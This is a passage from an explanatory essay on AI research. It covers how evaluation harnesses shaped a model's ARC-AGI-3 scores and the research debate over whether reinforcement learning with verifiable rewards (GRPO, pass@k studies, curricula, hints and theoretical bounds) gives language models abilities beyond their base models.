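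Like the memoryless agent in the T-maze, the model lost information it needed after observing it, but here the harness caused the loss. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, found a similar effect in its own tests of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. The table comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects, while the Provider Adapter preserves its reasoning and summarizes long histories.

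| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than with the Standard harness at the highest. The best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000. At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels.

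Astra scores 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter because each harness makes a different agent from the same model. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. These scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol scores 7.8%, which is still a large improvement that a change of harness can't explain.

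A third harness let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize notes that the people it tested had no such tools, so those results reflect the model and its tools together.

Rules about what a system may use also matter for ARC-AGI-2, an older benchmark made up of visual puzzles rather than games. Its main prize required a score of 85% in an annual contest, and for a time no team reached it. Four teams did in December 2026, according to the winning team's press release, OTS's *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). The winner scored 91.25% using open-source models without internet access, which ruled out any commercial model that runs on its developer's servers.

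Astra's near-perfect score is also limited evidence, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic and have fixed goals. ARC Prize cautions that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Once an agent works out a rule in one of these games, it can rely on that rule, which it couldn't do if the rules were partly random or changed during play.

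## Can reinforcement learning teach a language model what it never gets right?

Developers had trained the language models partly by reinforcement learning before the models played ARC-AGI-3. For mathematics and programming, the usual method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each action adds one *token*, a word or part of a word, to the text, and the model gets no reward until the text is complete.

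Reinforcement learning greatly raises language models' test scores. Researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Some doubt that it adds new abilities because a model learns from its rewards, and it earns none on a problem it never solves.

### Grading answers in groups

A popular algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model answer each problem several times. Each answer gets an *advantage* of

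(r − m) / s,

where r is the answer's reward, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation. The algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. If 2 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38.

If all 16 are wrong, r and m are both 0, so every advantage is 0. (A small constant added to s prevents division by zero.) The rewards for such a problem have no effect on the model, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The same happens if all 16 are right.

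Suppose the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A group of 16 attempts contains a success with probability 1 − 0.9999^16, or about 0.0016, so only about one group in 625 gives any training signal. If training goes through the problems 20 times with groups of 8, the model makes 160 attempts at each problem, and its chance of solving this one at least once is about 1.6%. That assumes its success rate stays the same, although training on other problems may raise it.

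Groups of attempts without a success are common. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the starting model failed all 8 attempts on 823 of 5,584 math training problems. It could probably have solved some of these with more attempts, since a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails eight times in a row 43% of the time.

### One attempt or hundreds

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If the model solves a problem with probability p and its answers are independent, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model's benchmark score is its average pass@k over all the problems. Training can raise pass@1 but lower pass@256, as in this invented example with two problems.

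| Model | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training makes the model reliable on A but removes its rare successes on B. The trained model does better than the *base model*, the one training started from, when each gets up to six attempts, and worse when each gets seven or more.

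Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern on every benchmark they tried. They compared base models with trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images, using mainly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts, in tests that allowed up to 1,024. On the Minerva mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points after 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

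With so many attempts, a model may hit on the right number by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to school-level problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

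Yue and colleagues also tried six algorithms, which gave similar results. Enlarging the groups from 8 answers to 32 helped slightly, but the base model still did better at large k. By contrast, a model that learned from a stronger model's written solutions, a method called *distillation*, beat the base model at every k. It started from the same base model as one of the models trained by reinforcement learning, so the network had the capacity for the extra ability.

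The abstract concludes that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model". The experiments support only the narrower claim that these training runs did not increase the number of problems a model could solve in a few hundred attempts. The claim that the base model already contains the trained model's reasoning rests partly on the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's answers, which was measured on only two problems. The paper limits its conclusion to current methods.

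### A programming language that no model had seen

Longer training might give a different result. Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) used a recipe called ProRL to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite ProRL as evidence for the optimistic view, because the trained model did better than the base model on two-dimensional letter puzzles that the base model handled poorly. But they note that large, mixed training sets make it hard to tell how a model learned a new strategy.

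They therefore built DELTA, a benchmark of artificial programming problems. Some come from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots that carry strips of coloured tape. The researchers invented a programming language for the game, so no model could have seen it before. In one family of problems, called HAS, the program must accept exactly those robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. HAS has 742 training problems and 100 test problems. The 4-billion-parameter base model made 128 attempts at each test problem and solved none of them.

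GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed every test. With partial credit for the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs fully correct. The researchers then continued training that model with the all-or-nothing reward. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, so training would have looked like a failure if they had stopped at step 400. The rate then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

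The base model may have had a small chance of success. If it failed 12,800 attempts in a row, its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,300, but it could have been 1 in 10,000. The claim that training only amplified an ability the model already had is nearly meaningless without a limit on the number of attempts, because, as Yue and colleagues concede, even random tokens would eventually produce a right answer. If the limit is 128 attempts, DELTA is a clear counterexample to the claim that training never goes beyond the base model.

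The same method failed on a harder family of *Manufactoria* problems, called PREPEND. Partial credit rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. In a separate experiment, a model learned to write simulations of bouncing balls with one complication at a time, such as gravity or a moving container. It then solved problems with some new pairs of complications 60–70% of the time, up from almost never, but still failed at qualitatively new kinds of motion.

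### Gains that the average hides

Work from 2026 helps explain why the two sides get different results, though it has not settled the dispute. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a falling pass@256 doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably close to 100% already. More training on that problem can't raise the figure much, but it may make the model's answers less varied, so that it stops solving other problems it used to solve only rarely.

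Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the total fell. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

When the researchers trained only on groups with no success, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would have learned nothing from these groups. Their rule instead gives every wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average, so each failure makes that answer less likely and other answers more likely. They built a full method on this idea and tested it on AIME 2025, a 30-problem contest. Within 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 16, the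 GRPO model 14 and the new model 19. On three larger benchmarks, the new model's pass@256 was at most 0.4 points above the base model's, so the method has so far mostly prevented losses in pass@256.

A broader comparison found very little gain on problems that the starting models always got wrong. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 published models with the models they started from, which could already write long chains of reasoning. Yang divides each gain in pass@1 into three parts. *Finishing* means answering before the token limit, *reliability* means being right more often after finishing, and *reach* means solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the reverse. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved,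 and just 3.5% of these successes held up.

One of the 20 was a later version of ProRL. At its training limit of 8,000 tokens, its entire gain in physics came from finishing its answers more often. Base models in general closed most of this gap in finishing when they had more tokens.

This is compatible with DELTA, because Yang measured what published recipes had achieved on general benchmarks, while Sun and colleagues chose a task on which the model had no measurable success and designed the training to overcome that obstacle. The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on a model still in its initial training on text raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. When the model had first learned from worked solutions, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable.

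Researchers have also looked inside the models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that seem to appear only during reinforcement learning. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes a model's outputs but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Both findings could be true, since the two papers measure different things.

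The two sides may also disagree about what counts as new. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 10,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 95%, it solves the whole problem about 60% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts combining steps in this way as a new ability, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

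### Getting a first success

Easier problems can provide the missing signal if they teach something that the hard ones need. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each. The model had to find the path from the centre to a given endpoint, and it never succeeded. Four algorithms failed to teach it, including one that encourages varied answers and two that reward individual steps.

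One of the two, VinePPO, judges a step by whether it improves the model's chance of finishing correctly. If the model can't reach a correct answer from any step, that chance is always 0, so the extra rewards are 0 too. The other method can use a second model to judge the steps. Prakash and Buvanesh tried judges that solved 65% and 85% of these problems, which made about half or more of the step rewards nonzero. The learner still failed, often filling its answers with repeated characters. Informative rewards are therefore not enough if the learner can't use them.

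The researchers then mixed in networks with five branches of five points, without changing the algorithm, and the model learned the hard task. Networks with only two branches didn't help, because the model learned to check two branches and stop. Networks with only two points per branch didn't help either, because the model could look up the answer without searching. Mixing in all three kinds worked, so a developer doesn't need to know in advance which kind will help.

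Sun and colleagues found the same with *Manufactoria*. Practice on a related family of pattern-matching problems led to success on HAS, but practice on an equally difficult family of number-comparison problems did not.

Hints work by starting the model closer to the answer. *POPE* (2026) gives the model the opening of a correct solution, just long enough for it to succeed once, and trains it on an equal mix of problems with and without this hint. The model gradually learns to solve hard problems without hints, including ones on which standard reinforcement learning had failed.

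Some methods give the model more help by showing it solutions before reinforcement learning. Cai and colleagues had a model attempt each training problem up to 256 times, then showed it a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond its limit. They then trained it with ordinary GRPO on problems they had chosen for their difficulty. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points above the base models', while standard training lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the new information came from the teacher, although the paper's title credits reinforcement learning. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) also fine-tunes the model before reinforcement learning, using solutions that combine the model's own reasoning with an expert's.

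The simplest way to explore more is to sample more answers. *BroRL* (2025) uses much larger groups of answers and reports more stable learning. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a group of 512 contains a success about 5% of the time, and a group would need about 6,900 answers to have an even chance of containing one. Larger groups therefore help when successes are rare, but would not be practical at a success rate of one in a billion.

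Another idea is to have a second model grade the reasoning. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, such a judge could distinguish promising attempts from hopeless ones even when every final answer was wrong. But when the researchers trained only on problems that the base model mostly failed, the judge's rewards worked less well than rewards based on the answer key.

Sometimes the model lacks a basic skill that every solution needs. In *LLMZero* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0% on nine chemistry tasks under every training schedule tried, because it couldn't write valid chemical formulas in the required notation. Teaching the model the notation first might still work.

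### From "did not" to "cannot"

The negative results cover much less than "reinforcement learning".

| Failure | Algorithm | Reward | Extent of training | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gain at large k (Yue and colleagues) | Six in controlled runs, plus published models | Right answer, or all tests passed | Groups of 8 or 32 in controlled runs | Mostly 7 to 32 billion parameters |
| Little reach (Yang) | 20 published recipes | Right answer | As published | Reasoning models, 1.5 to 32 billion |
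| PREPEND unsolved (Sun and colleagues) | GRPO | Share of tests passed | Until progress levelled off | 4 billion |
| Ten-branch network unsolved (Prakash and Buvanesh) | Four | Right path, plus step rewards in two cases | Normally up to 24 hours or 1,000 iterations | 1.5 billion |

The last failure disappeared when the researchers changed the training problems.

*Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes the training of a trillion-parameter model, makes the more general claim that the knowledge a model has before reinforcement learning is "a rigid upper bound". Taken literally, this is false. Suppose the task is to guess a secret four-digit code, and the model starts by guessing at random. With groups of 16 guesses, about one group in 625 contains the code, and GRPO then makes that code more likely. After enough such successes, the model reliably produces a code that was nowhere in its earlier training.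 With a 20-digit code, it would never succeed often enough to learn. The base model therefore limits what can be learned in a feasible number of guesses.

Theorists measure this difficulty with a *coverage coefficient*, which is roughly how many times more likely good answers must become. For the four-digit code, it is 10,000. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) considers algorithms that can only sample answers from the base model and find out whether complete answers are right. It proves that the number of answers such an algorithm must check grows at least in proportion to this coefficient in the worst case. The proof uses random strings of 0s and 1s, like the lock that gives no sign of progress. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a related bound on how many answers an algorithm must sample from the model, unless it checks nearly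 as many answers as exist.

A better algorithm can't avoid this difficulty. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows, for a family of combination locks, that the difficulty comes from a lack of information rather than a flaw in policy-gradient methods such as GRPO. Better feedback can help. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tasks that take exponentially more episodes to learn when the only reward comes at the end than when each step has its own reward.

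A proof that reinforcement learning cannot teach a task would therefore have to fix the base model, the feedback and the number of attempts. It would then have to show that all wrong answers look alike to the learner, and that nothing else in its training, such as easier problems, hints or its own knowledge, makes the right answer easier to find. As with the locks, it would have to cover a family of problems with different answers.

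In the experiment, one 4-billion-parameter model didn't learn PREPEND from partial credit, but nobody has shown that reinforcement learning can't teach it. Partial credit gives some wrong programs higher scores than others, and training on other *Manufactoria* families might teach skills that PREPEND needs.
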